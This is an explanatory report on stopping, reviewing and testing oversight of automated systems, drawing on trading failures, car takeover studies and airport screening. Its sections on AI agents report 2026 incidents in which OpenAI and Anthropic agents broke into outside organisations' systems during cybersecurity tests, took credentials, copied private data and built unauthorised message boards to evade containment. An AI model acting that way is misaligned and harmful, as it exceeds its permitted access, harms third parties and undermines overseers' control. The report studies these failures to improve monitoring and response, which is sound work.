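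The firm can also withdraw gradually, by opening no new positions and letting the software close or hedge the existing ones. This works well when the algorithm is working correctly and the firm is stopping for another reason, such as a planned shutdown or a market that has become too volatile. It is dangerous when the algorithm is faulty, because the faulty software has to carry out the withdrawal. If a fault costs $200,000 a minute, ten minutes of gradual withdrawal costs $2 million, compared with $100,000 in the market maker's example.

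An exchange could also stop a firm's trading if the firm fails to do so itself. After Knight Capital's error in 2012, Markets Media reported a proposal, supported by an industry working group, for exchanges to halt a broker whose trading volume passed a preset threshold. This would work even if nobody at the broker noticed a problem, but volume alone doesn't show whether the cause is a runaway program or a very large client order.

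### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for its order router so that the firm could take part. The router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

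Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July 2012, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and no procedure required such a check.

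At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth didn't keep count of what it had bought and sold, and it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the fault ran, although that figure includes losses on positions it still held when the orders stopped.

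By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. If the whole market had risen or fallen, gains on one position would have largely offset losses on the other. A 1% fall in every share would have lost Knight only about $3.5 million. The actual loss was about 7% of the two positions combined, probably because Knight's own trading had moved prices against it. In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. A kill switch pressed at that point could not have undone the trades or the losses.

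### Why the people who saw the fault did not stop it

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account held trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer order, and it had a limit of $2 million. At the average rate the unwanted positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

Nothing happened when the account exceeded its limit, because Knight had not linked the limit to the software that sent orders. Knight's main risk display, PMON, showed positions only after trades were made. It produced no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the staff watching it had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and reported wrong figures that morning. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Another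 trading group at Knight did have strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology staff had to look for the cause while the router kept trading. To fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Undoing the latest change is a sensible response to many software faults, but the old code was still on those servers, and further customer orders now set off Power Peg there too. If staff had disconnected the router first, the mistake would have done no harm in the market.

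The SEC's order criticised Knight for lacking clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC did not suggest that disconnecting the router was technically impossible, so the main obstacle may have been that nobody had decided in advance when to do it. The disruption would have been tolerable because the router normally handled about 1% of US share trading or slightly more, and Knight could have kept most of its business running. At the average rate of loss, stopping after five minutes would have cost about $51 million instead of $460 million, though the real saving is uncertain because losses may not have grown steadily.

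The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, in its first enforcement case under the market access rule.

### What to settle in advance

Knight's staff spent time on a diagnosis they did not need. Whether to stop first depends on the probability *p* that the fault is real, the loss *L* from waiting for a diagnosis if it is, and the cost *C* of an unnecessary stop. Stopping first is cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when

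*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If a fault loses $200,000 a minute and diagnosis takes five minutes, *L* is $1 million. If an unnecessary stop costs $50,000, staff should stop the system before diagnosing the problem whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 5%. At Knight's rate of loss, five minutes cost about $50 million, so stopping first would have been justified at a 2% chance of a real fault, even if an unnecessary stop cost $1 million.

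People are unlikely to stop a system over a 5% chance that something is wrong if they expect to be blamed for a false alarm. The firm therefore has to let everyone on the monitoring desk stop trading without asking, and state that it will not punish anyone for doing so in good faith. Requiring a manager's approval makes more sense for a system that does little harm while staff wait for an answer or that is very expensive to interrupt.

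The firm also needs to choose in advance the sign that triggers a stop, so that nobody has to estimate *p* while the firm is losing money. For Knight, a good sign would have been an unmatched position above its $2 million limit. The display should show the limit beside the current position. Better still, the software can stop trading at the limit and leave the diagnosis to people.

A warning sign should come with a default action. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by agents on 27 June. On-call staff investigated and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

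OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out a stricter rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Thirty minutes would have cost Knight about $300 million, so a trading desk would need a limit of seconds. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that estimate is generous because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

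An alert also has to reach someone who knows they are responsible for answering it. Knight sent its 97 emails to a group, and each member could assume that a colleague would deal with them. OpenAI now pages researchers and security engineers automatically. A firm can go further by requiring the person on duty to acknowledge the page within a minute and having the software call a second person if they don't.

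Rehearsals show whether these arrangements work. The firm can introduce a harmless fault into a test system without warning the desk, then time how long it takes to stop the last order. It should repeat the exercise when the usual manager is away. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the faulty basket, and a rehearsal can reveal this kind of difficulty. The firm also needs to end the exercise safely. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks lost nearly $7.5 million after it kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to produce prices on Monday morning.

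Restarting deserves more caution than stopping because there is usually time to think. The person who approves a restart should know what went wrong and have an accurate record of the firm's positions. Preferably, it should be someone whose profits don't depend on resuming.

In early July, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal server that supplied software packages, which they had also been using as an unauthorised message board. The security team blocked one route to higher privileges and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations without understanding what the board meant for containing the agents. By 8 July the agents had built another board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

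### Taking over a car

A trader can halt an algorithm before deciding what to do next, but a driver who takes over from a car's software has to drive immediately. Researchers have therefore measured takeover time, the time a person needs to resume control after a request or a fault.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average times that drivers took to resume control, drawn from 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 85 metres. The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

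| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Warning by sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The last comparison rests on only a few studies. The other comparisons suggest that practice helps and that drivers use extra time when they have it. A driver who takes over slowly may therefore have checked the mirrors first.

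Nearly all these studies used simulators, where a slow reaction can't injure anyone. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an average reaction time of only 1.14 seconds, calculated from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported from real cars. Those drivers may have been watching the road already, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would react.

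Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. In one group that Liang and colleagues list, drivers took 3.41 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.39. If the times followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 100 would need nearly eight seconds or more. A car that allowed everyone five seconds would not give that driver enough time. But drivers may treat very early requests as false alarms.

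Taking hold of the wheel is the easier part of taking over from an automated car. Liang and colleagues distinguish between being physically ready to drive and first deliberately steering or braking. Earlier research found that the time drivers need to become physically ready varies little across situations, perhaps because the response is largely reflex. The time to the first deliberate action depends more on what is happening on the road. Young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

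Even that measure ends too early to show whether the driver understood the situation. A driver can brake hard without knowing that a lorry is close behind. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously. They also cite a finding that moving the arms to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the warning. This is consistent with the distinction between responding and understanding, because recognising a request to take over is much simpler than working out where the other cars are and what they will do next.

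Recordings from real roads show that danger can increase after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when its assistance system switched off. They measured time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

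These drivers were already responsible for watching the road, and many began to act before the system disengaged. The gap narrowed partly because a car keeps closing in until its brakes have slowed it enough. The study can't show how much of the narrowing came from poor understanding, or what would have happened if the software had stayed in control. It does show that designers should not treat the handover as the end of the danger. The car needs to keep its collision protection running while the driver catches up.

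After a kill switch stops an automated trading system, someone on the trading desk has to take over and decide which positions to keep, hedge or sell. That person will decide faster if the screen already shows each position and the client order behind it.

### Interrupting an AI agent

Stopping an AI agent can leave a task unfinished, much as a kill switch can leave a hedge incomplete. If a customer asks an agent to move $20,000 from one fund to another and interrupts it after the sale but before the purchase, the money stays in cash, and the customer may not realise it. An agent may also have scheduled a job or started another program that keeps running after the agent stops.

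A developer can reduce this risk by having software outside the agent record each completed step, and by marking steps that belong together. An ordinary pause then takes effect only after the agent finishes the current group. If the agent is doing something dangerous, it must stop at once. A person can then use the record to finish or reverse the work.

Stopping a system can leave work to do on other people's computers. When OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, its agents had already taken passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face's servers and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They had also gained a foothold in an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal. Ending the runs reversed none of this. Only Hugging Face could replace its credentials and clean its servers, so the procedure for stopping a system has to include telling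 the people affected.

OpenAI also had to stop people from restarting the model mainly responsible, so it quarantined that model's weights, the files of numbers that it consists of. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access. OpenAI later paused some training of newer models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

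Anthropic paused some of its work after incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. Anthropic also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in the riskier environments, for several weeks according to Fortune reporter Nolan (2026).

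Both companies are now moving the first response from people to software. Anthropic has added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the agent's next action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Automatic stopping suits tests and training, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes computing time. It is harder to justify when an agent is halfway through a payment or a repair to a live system, because stopping can itself do damage.

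People still decide when work resumes. Anthropic restarted outside evaluations after its partners adopted new practices, such as checking the isolation before every test. It kept some high-risk training environments closed until staff could review them by hand. OpenAI kept many workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, and gave priority to safety research. These are the companies' own accounts, and in both cases the company that wanted to resume training also judged whether it was safe.

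## Reviewing decisions after the fact

A kill switch helps only with faults that someone notices while the system is running. Other faults are invisible then, because each action looks normal by itself or the evidence against it doesn't exist yet. Someone who examines the records a day or a month later can find some of these. By then the harm has happened, so review is mainly useful for preventing a repeat or remedying the harm.

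### What shows up only in the records

Insider dealing means trading on important information that is not yet public. In June 2024 a client of Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a London broker, bought contracts for difference (bets on a share's price without owning the share) on a company it had never traded before. Shortly after the market closed that day, media reported a possible takeover bid. The price jumped the next day and the client sold at a profit of £433,685, according to the FCA's 2026 notice against the broker. This doesn't prove that the client knew about the bid, but nobody watching the purchase live could have found its timing suspicious, because the news was not out.

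Some market manipulation becomes clear only when it is repeated. In spoofing, a trader places a large sell order that they don't intend to fill, waits for the price to dip, buys at the lower price and cancels the sell order. Traders cancel orders all the time, so one such sequence means little, but 40 in a month are hard to explain as legitimate trading.

Reviewing many orders together also makes gradual drift in a model easier to find. Suppose an algorithm handles 200 orders a day worth $1 million each, and its performance slowly worsens as the market changes, until it costs clients an extra $200 an order. Ordinary price movements shift the result of each order by about $5,000 either way, which hides the extra cost. Averaged over 2,500 orders, that variation shrinks to $5,000 ÷ √2,500 = $100, and the $200 begins to stand out. Collecting 2,500 orders takes twelve and a half trading days,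 during which clients lose $500,000.

Small errors can add up in the same way. The broker Infinox failed to send the FCA 46,053 reports of trades made through one account, according to the law firm CMS's *FCA: Final Notice: Infinox Capital Limited* (2026). An outside review commissioned after the trades found the omission, and the FCA found it independently in the data it had received.

### From an alert to a report

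UK and EU law require firms that arrange or execute trades to look for and report suspicious orders and trades. This usually takes four steps, and Dinosaur had trouble with all of them.

Software automatically flags orders and trades that match a set of scenarios, each describing a pattern such as spoofing. The firm chooses the scenarios and their settings. Dinosaur's insider dealing scenario looked back seven days (five working days) from a piece of news. In early 2025 a client built up a large position over several days and sold it after news of a possible sale, making about £3.4 million. The software flagged the size of the orders but not the possible insider dealing, which the FCA says a longer look-back period would have caught.

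In triage, an analyst closes the alerts that have an innocent explanation and escalates the rest. At Dinosaur, a compliance officer reviewed every alert the next trading day. At Citigroup, analysts based mainly in Belfast did this work. Triage can become a bottleneck, as the FCA found in 2025 at firms where a few staff had a large volume of alerts to review.

To investigate an alert, someone who knows more about the product or the client checks whether the client had traded the share before and what was public at the time. Citigroup's analysts passed difficult alerts to compliance advisers who specialised in particular products. For the June 2024 trade, Dinosaur's staff misread the date of the news report, thought the client had bought after it was published, and closed the alerts.

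A firm must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) without delay once it has reasonable suspicion, even if it has no proof. The FCA also combines data from many firms to run its own surveillance, which can reveal patterns that no single broker sees.

Dinosaur checked the quality of this work every month, but only for alerts that staff had already investigated or the software had rated high-risk. If an analyst wrongly closed any other alert, the monthly check would not find the mistake.

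### Dinosaur: fewer alerts, more trades

In June 2024, Dinosaur introduced a system that let clients trade directly on exchanges. The firm's biggest failure was not making sure that its surveillance software received the orders, so for four months the software produced no alerts about trades on the new system.

The number of trades rose by 45% over this period and the number of alerts fell by 42%, so alerts per trade fell by 60% (0.58 ÷ 1.45 = 0.40). This should have prompted someone to look for a fault. The board's monthly reports gave the number of alerts without the previous months' figures, so the directors could not see the fall.

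The firm missed other chances to find the fault. In August the FCA asked about errors in the firm's trade reports, and Dinosaur traced them to the new system in what it called a thorough review, but didn't notice the missing surveillance. When traders raised concerns about a trade, nobody checked whether the software had also flagged it. The FCA thinks such a check would probably have exposed the fault sooner. The firm found it on 24 September, after the FCA asked why it had received no reports about certain trades.

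In July 2025 Dinosaur ran the 2,194 missed trades, worth $3.05 billion, through a new surveillance system. The review produced 2,916 alerts, almost all for possible insider dealing, and led to several late reports to the FCA. Stored records made the review possible, but it came at least nine months after the trades. The FCA fined the firm £338,000.

### Citigroup: not knowing what the software covered

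For 18 months, Citigroup did not know which types of market abuse its surveillance software could detect. In July 2016 a new law, the Market Abuse Regulation, required firms to monitor orders as well as completed trades, and to cover more markets. The FCA fined Citigroup's London broker £12.6 million in 2022 for failing to implement the law properly.

To find the gaps, the bank had to list every type of abuse, match each one to the products it traded, and check whether its software would detect it. One compliance team drew up this analysis and asked another to approve it in June 2016. The second team refused because it disputed many of the ratings. A week later it marked its own objective for the new law complete, and in October the bank told its board that the work was finished.

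By October 2017 the analysis listed more than 900 gaps without ranking them, and the bank's project office warned that they could take years to close. Reviewers then found that many of the gaps did not apply to the products concerned. The version finished in January 2018 sorted the risks by likelihood and impact.

| Risk tier | Risks | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
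| **1 (most serious)** | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 74 | 28 | 11 | 35 |
| **3** | 148 | 49 | 12 | 87 |
| **4** | 298 | 38 | 17 | 243 |
| **Tail** | 77 | 32 | 15 | 30 |

The software covered all of the most serious risks, but it did not cover 395 of the 617 risks overall. In commodities, which made up less than 1% of the bank's daily volume, it covered none of the 20 third-tier risks. These gaps don't mean that abuse took place.

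Citigroup had budgeted about $230,000 for the work in 2016 but never spent it, because without a finished analysis nobody knew what to build. In 2018 it spent about $14.5 million and used 181,914 staff-hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people.

### How many actions to review

When people review only a sample of a system's actions, simple formulas show what the sample can reveal.

Suppose *k* faulty actions exist and a reviewer examines each action with probability *f*. Each fault escapes with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore

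1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share reviewed | 1 fault | 10 faults | 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| **10%** | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| **50%** | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A small sample of decisions usually reveals common faults but often misses rare ones. If a small fraction *f* of decisions are faulty, reviewers need a random sample of about 3/*f* decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault.

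*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. If there were only six, a random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, Anthropic would have needed to review a random 39% of the runs, or about 55,000. Two of the three organisations were each affected by a single run, so a sample of that size would have had a 39% chance of finding each of those two breaches.

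A sample with no faults still puts an upper limit on the likely fault rate. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random reviews find no faults is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the fault rate. To claim fewer than one fault in 1,000, a firm needs about 3,000 reviews with no faults, which take 100 hours at two minutes each. If one review finds a fault, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the firm needs about 4,700 reviews in total for the same claim.

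A breach rate below one in 1,000 can still be too high. About one in 23,500 of Anthropic's runs was affected, so a random sample of 3,000 would have had an 88% chance of containing none of them. With such a sample, the company could have correctly claimed a rate below one in 1,000 while missing all three breaches. A clean sample is also evidence only about the system that produced it, so a firm that retrains its model needs a new sample.

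### Reviewers who miss things

Both formulas hold only if the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only a share *h* of the faults, the chance of finding at least one drops to 1 − (1 − *fh*)^*k*, and the upper bound rises to 3/(*hn*).

If ten decisions are faulty and 10% of all decisions are sampled for review, a perfect reviewer has a 65% chance of finding at least one fault. A reviewer who catches half the faults they see has a 40% chance, and would need 6,000 clean reviews to support the same claim that a perfect reviewer could support with 3,000. Reviewers as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's approval study, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would need about 22,000.

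This correction assumes that misses are random. If a reviewer never recognises a certain kind of fault, repeating the same kind of review won't help. An analyst who knows nothing about takeovers, for example, could examine 10,000 trades and still learn little about insider dealing.

### Random samples and risky ones

Reviewers can find more faults by looking where faults are likely. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 orders, 20 of them faulty, and can review 1,000. A random sample has an 18% chance of including at least one faulty order. Suppose also that 5,000 orders look risky, perhaps because the client has never traded the share before, and that 12 of the faulty orders are among them. If the firm samples only from this group, it reviews one in five of the risky orders and has a 93% chance of finding at least one fault.

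Sampling orders by risk finds more faults on average than random sampling whenever the targeted group has a higher fault rate than the orders as a whole. If the risk score is useless, the two rates are the same and the firm gains nothing. If the score is misleading, the firm can expect to find fewer faults than it would with a random sample.

But the firm learns nothing about the other 95,000 orders, which contain eight faults. It also can't apply the 3/*n* bound to all its orders, because it did not choose the sample at random. Dinosaur's monthly check had this weakness, which was worse because its staff had no document explaining what the software counted as high-risk.

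A firm can split its reviews between risky orders and a random sample of the rest. With 800 reviews of risky orders, the chance of finding a fault among them is still 88%. The other 200 reviews go to the random sample, which is too small to show much on its own. But if the firm draws a new sample every day and finds no faults for 15 days, it has the 3,000 clean reviews needed to say that fewer than one in 1,000 of those remaining orders is faulty.

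### How long AI developers took to notice

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. They found this through later reviews, when the records had already existed for weeks or months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal** | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
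| **Anthropic: three organisations** | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |

During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public data on the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics from Australia's national health insurance system. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, and apologises. OpenAI told the agency responsible that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

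OpenAI found the incident while reviewing past training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened.

Anthropic began its own review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It found signs of trouble that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The earliest had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April it happened. The review was quick, and most of the delay came from nobody having looked for this problem. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time or reviewing them more thoroughly could have helped. A monthly search for unexpected internet access might have found the April incident by the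 end of May.

Such a search is easier when the reviewers know what to look for, as Anthropic's did after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's wider search for unintended behaviour has been much slower and more expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses AI models running on around 7,000 specialised chips, and costs more than $500,000 a day. On 29 September, OpenAI was still finding incidents from June, including one in which its agents had accessed a New South Wales government site (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian).

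Outsiders can't be relied on to notice problems first. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. As an exception, Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests for both developers, told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet from a misconfigured test. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own incidents two days earlier.

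Finding an incident helps the people affected only after someone tells them. OpenAI took another 29 days to contact the Australian agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It emailed a public address for security tips, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September, so the portal stayed open to the same attack for almost five weeks after OpenAI recorded the breach. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

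## Testing what the monitoring catches

A firm that relies on people to watch a system or review its decisions needs to know how much they miss. It can find out by planting faults and counting how many its staff report. Ordinary records can't show this, because a faulty order that nobody noticed looks the same in them as a sound one.

### Planting faults among normal cases

A trading firm can test its human monitors by planting faults based on its own incidents and near misses, and should include faults that are hard to spot as well as obvious ones. Without warning, test staff add a fault to the live monitoring screen, such as a false position that keeps growing after the client's order is complete. Software that the monitors don't control must stop any planted order from reaching the exchange. It must also reveal the test as soon as someone reports the fault, before they halt real trading.

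For each planted fault, the firm records whether anyone reported it and, if so, how long that took. It also counts how many sound cases the same people reported, because someone who reports everything will catch every planted fault.

Tests should measure detection time from when the fault enters the system. In the 95 failed runs by AI agents that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap before the failure became visible was another 67% of the run. A monitor who reacts within seconds of the visible failure may still have missed the fault for most of the time it was present.

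A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of faults that monitors catch. If they report 15 of 25 planted faults, the measured hit rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 41% to 79%. If they report 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

The firm can also replay a recorded trading day with faults added, so that every monitor faces the same cases. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of deceptive web pages, used recordings of an AI agent at work partly for this reason. But people know they are taking a test and probably pay more attention than usual.

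The firm can test whether people notice and judge a problem by planting faults on a screen, and whether they can end it by running the stop rehearsals described earlier. It should keep the slowest time for each part of the response in those rehearsals, as well as the average. If conditions stay the same, the eleventh rehearsal has a one in eleven chance of being slower than all of the first ten.

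### False threat images at airports

Airports have tested their security staff this way for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener examines the image again without it. EU rules require extra training for screeners who detect less than a set share of the added items.

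In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They first asked how many false images a screener must see before the score is reliable. Some images are harder than others, so a good screener can score badly by happening to get the hard ones.

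Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but a decision about one screener, such as requiring retraining, calls for at least 0.8.

| Reliability wanted | False images needed per screener, first half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

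Screeners saw an average of 345 false images per half-year. In the last half-year, telling good screeners from poor ones required 728 images each, and no screener saw that many. The number needed had risen because the average hit rate rose, which left less difference between good and poor screeners. Screeners may have become better at the job, or they may have come to recognise the stored images.

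The figures follow a standard formula. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Suppose 100 planted faults per person give individual scores a reliability of 0.7 on a trading desk. Reaching 0.9 would take about 386 faults per person, or about a year and a half of testing at one per trading day. At that rate, a desk of ten people would face 100 faults between them in two weeks, so a firm can measure the desk's overall performance long before it can fairly rank the people on it.

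The airport also ran almost 1,200 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through its checkpoints. Screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding an item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in a screener's score on false images. These scores therefore measure a real skill, but they overstate it. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of false images to find 90% of actual threats.

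The study's statistical model implies that an average screener at one checkpoint would find a gun about 82% of the time in the easiest grade of covert test, 61% in the middle grade and 35% in the hardest. A firm that tests its monitors only with easy faults could therefore overestimate how often they catch faults in general.

### How planted faults can mislead

People may notice a planted fault only because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 false images. In 34% of the images, they saw a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images added to loose items in a tray but only 8% of those added to bags. People could recognize a planted trade in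 the same way if it always appeared at 11 o'clock or came from a client they had never heard of.

Planted faults also make faults more common (the airport added false images to 2.9% of bags), and people report common targets more readily than rare ones. A short test with many planted faults therefore overstates how well people perform on an ordinary day. If the firm plants faults permanently, people should also catch a larger share of real faults, provided they can't tell the two apart.

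A change in how often threats appear can distort the usual measure of sensitivity, *z*(*r*) − *z*(*f*), where *r* is the hit rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) examines a version for baggage screening that gives less weight to false alarms and is proportional to *z*(*r*) − 0.6*z*(*f*). For example, a screener might find 84% of threats with 10% false alarms when threats are common, and 64% with 1% false alarms when they are rare. The usual measure rises from 2.3 to 2.7, which would imply that the screener had improved. The adjusted measure stays about the same, which suggests that only the screener's readiness to report has changed.

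Buser and colleagues could not calculate either measure, because the airport's system did not separate false alarms from bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as oversized liquids. A trading firm can avoid this problem by having staff record why they stopped each order.

Immediate feedback can mislead screeners who have only seen false threats. When the machine shows that a suspicious item is not a false image, they may assume that the bag is safe. Covert tests with real items help correct this assumption. They also test manual searches, which false images cannot do.

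Covert tests of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at US airports, show how much results depend on the test. In 2015, undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA staff in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. These tests involved body scanners at eight airports (Defense Daily), so they are not comparable with bag searches in Europe. *TSA Airport Checks Are ‘Disturbingly’ Bad at Spotting Weapons* (Bach, 2017) cites an unnamed source who put the 2017 failure rate at around 80%. Equipment and procedures contributed to the failures, as did screeners, so a failed covert test does not by itself show that a person was inattentive.

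An organisation that tests itself may also produce flattering results. An outside contractor's tests indicated that one of TSA's own covert testing programmes had probably overstated its screeners' performance, according to GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress. Some airports had also failed to submit test data. GAO later recommended that TSA examine whether its tests were covert and consistent (HSToday). A trading desk's manager should not choose the planted faults, for much the same reason.

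### When a person adds value

A good hit rate does not guarantee that a person is worth having, because people also override decisions that were right. The person adds value if

*p* · *h* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *C* + the cost of the person per case.

Here *p* is the system's error rate, *h* is the share of errors the person catches, and *f* is the share of sound decisions they override. *L* is the loss from an error, and *C* is the loss from overriding a sound decision.

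Suppose the system is wrong in 1% of cases, and the person monitoring it catches 60% of its errors but also overrides 5% of its correct decisions. In 100 cases, the person on average catches 0.6 errors and overrides 4.95 correct decisions.

| | Saved per 100 cases | Lost per 100 cases, before wages |
|---|---|---|
| **An error costs the same as a wrong override** (*L* = *C*) | 0.6*C* | 4.95*C* |
| **An error costs 20 times as much** (*L* = 20*C*) | 12*C* | 4.95*C* |

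The person does more harm than good in the first scenario, even if unpaid, but helps in the second. Before wages, the person breaks even when an error costs 8.25 times as much as a wrong override, and wages raise that ratio. If a wrong override costs $100 and the person costs $2 per case, the net gain in the second scenario is $505 per 100 cases.

The same person can lose more money than they save once the system improves. If the system's error rate falls to 0.1% and *L* = 20*C*, the person saves only 1.2*C* per 100 cases and loses about 5*C*. They would have to cut their wrong overrides to about 1.2% to break even before wages. A firm therefore needs to repeat the calculation after each major upgrade.

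The hit rate in the formula, *h*, should cover only errors that nothing else would stop. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the testers added only 0.6 percentage points to what the automatic checker blocked, so *h* was about 0.6% with that checker in place. Likewise, *L* should include only the loss the person prevents, which shrinks with every minute of delay.

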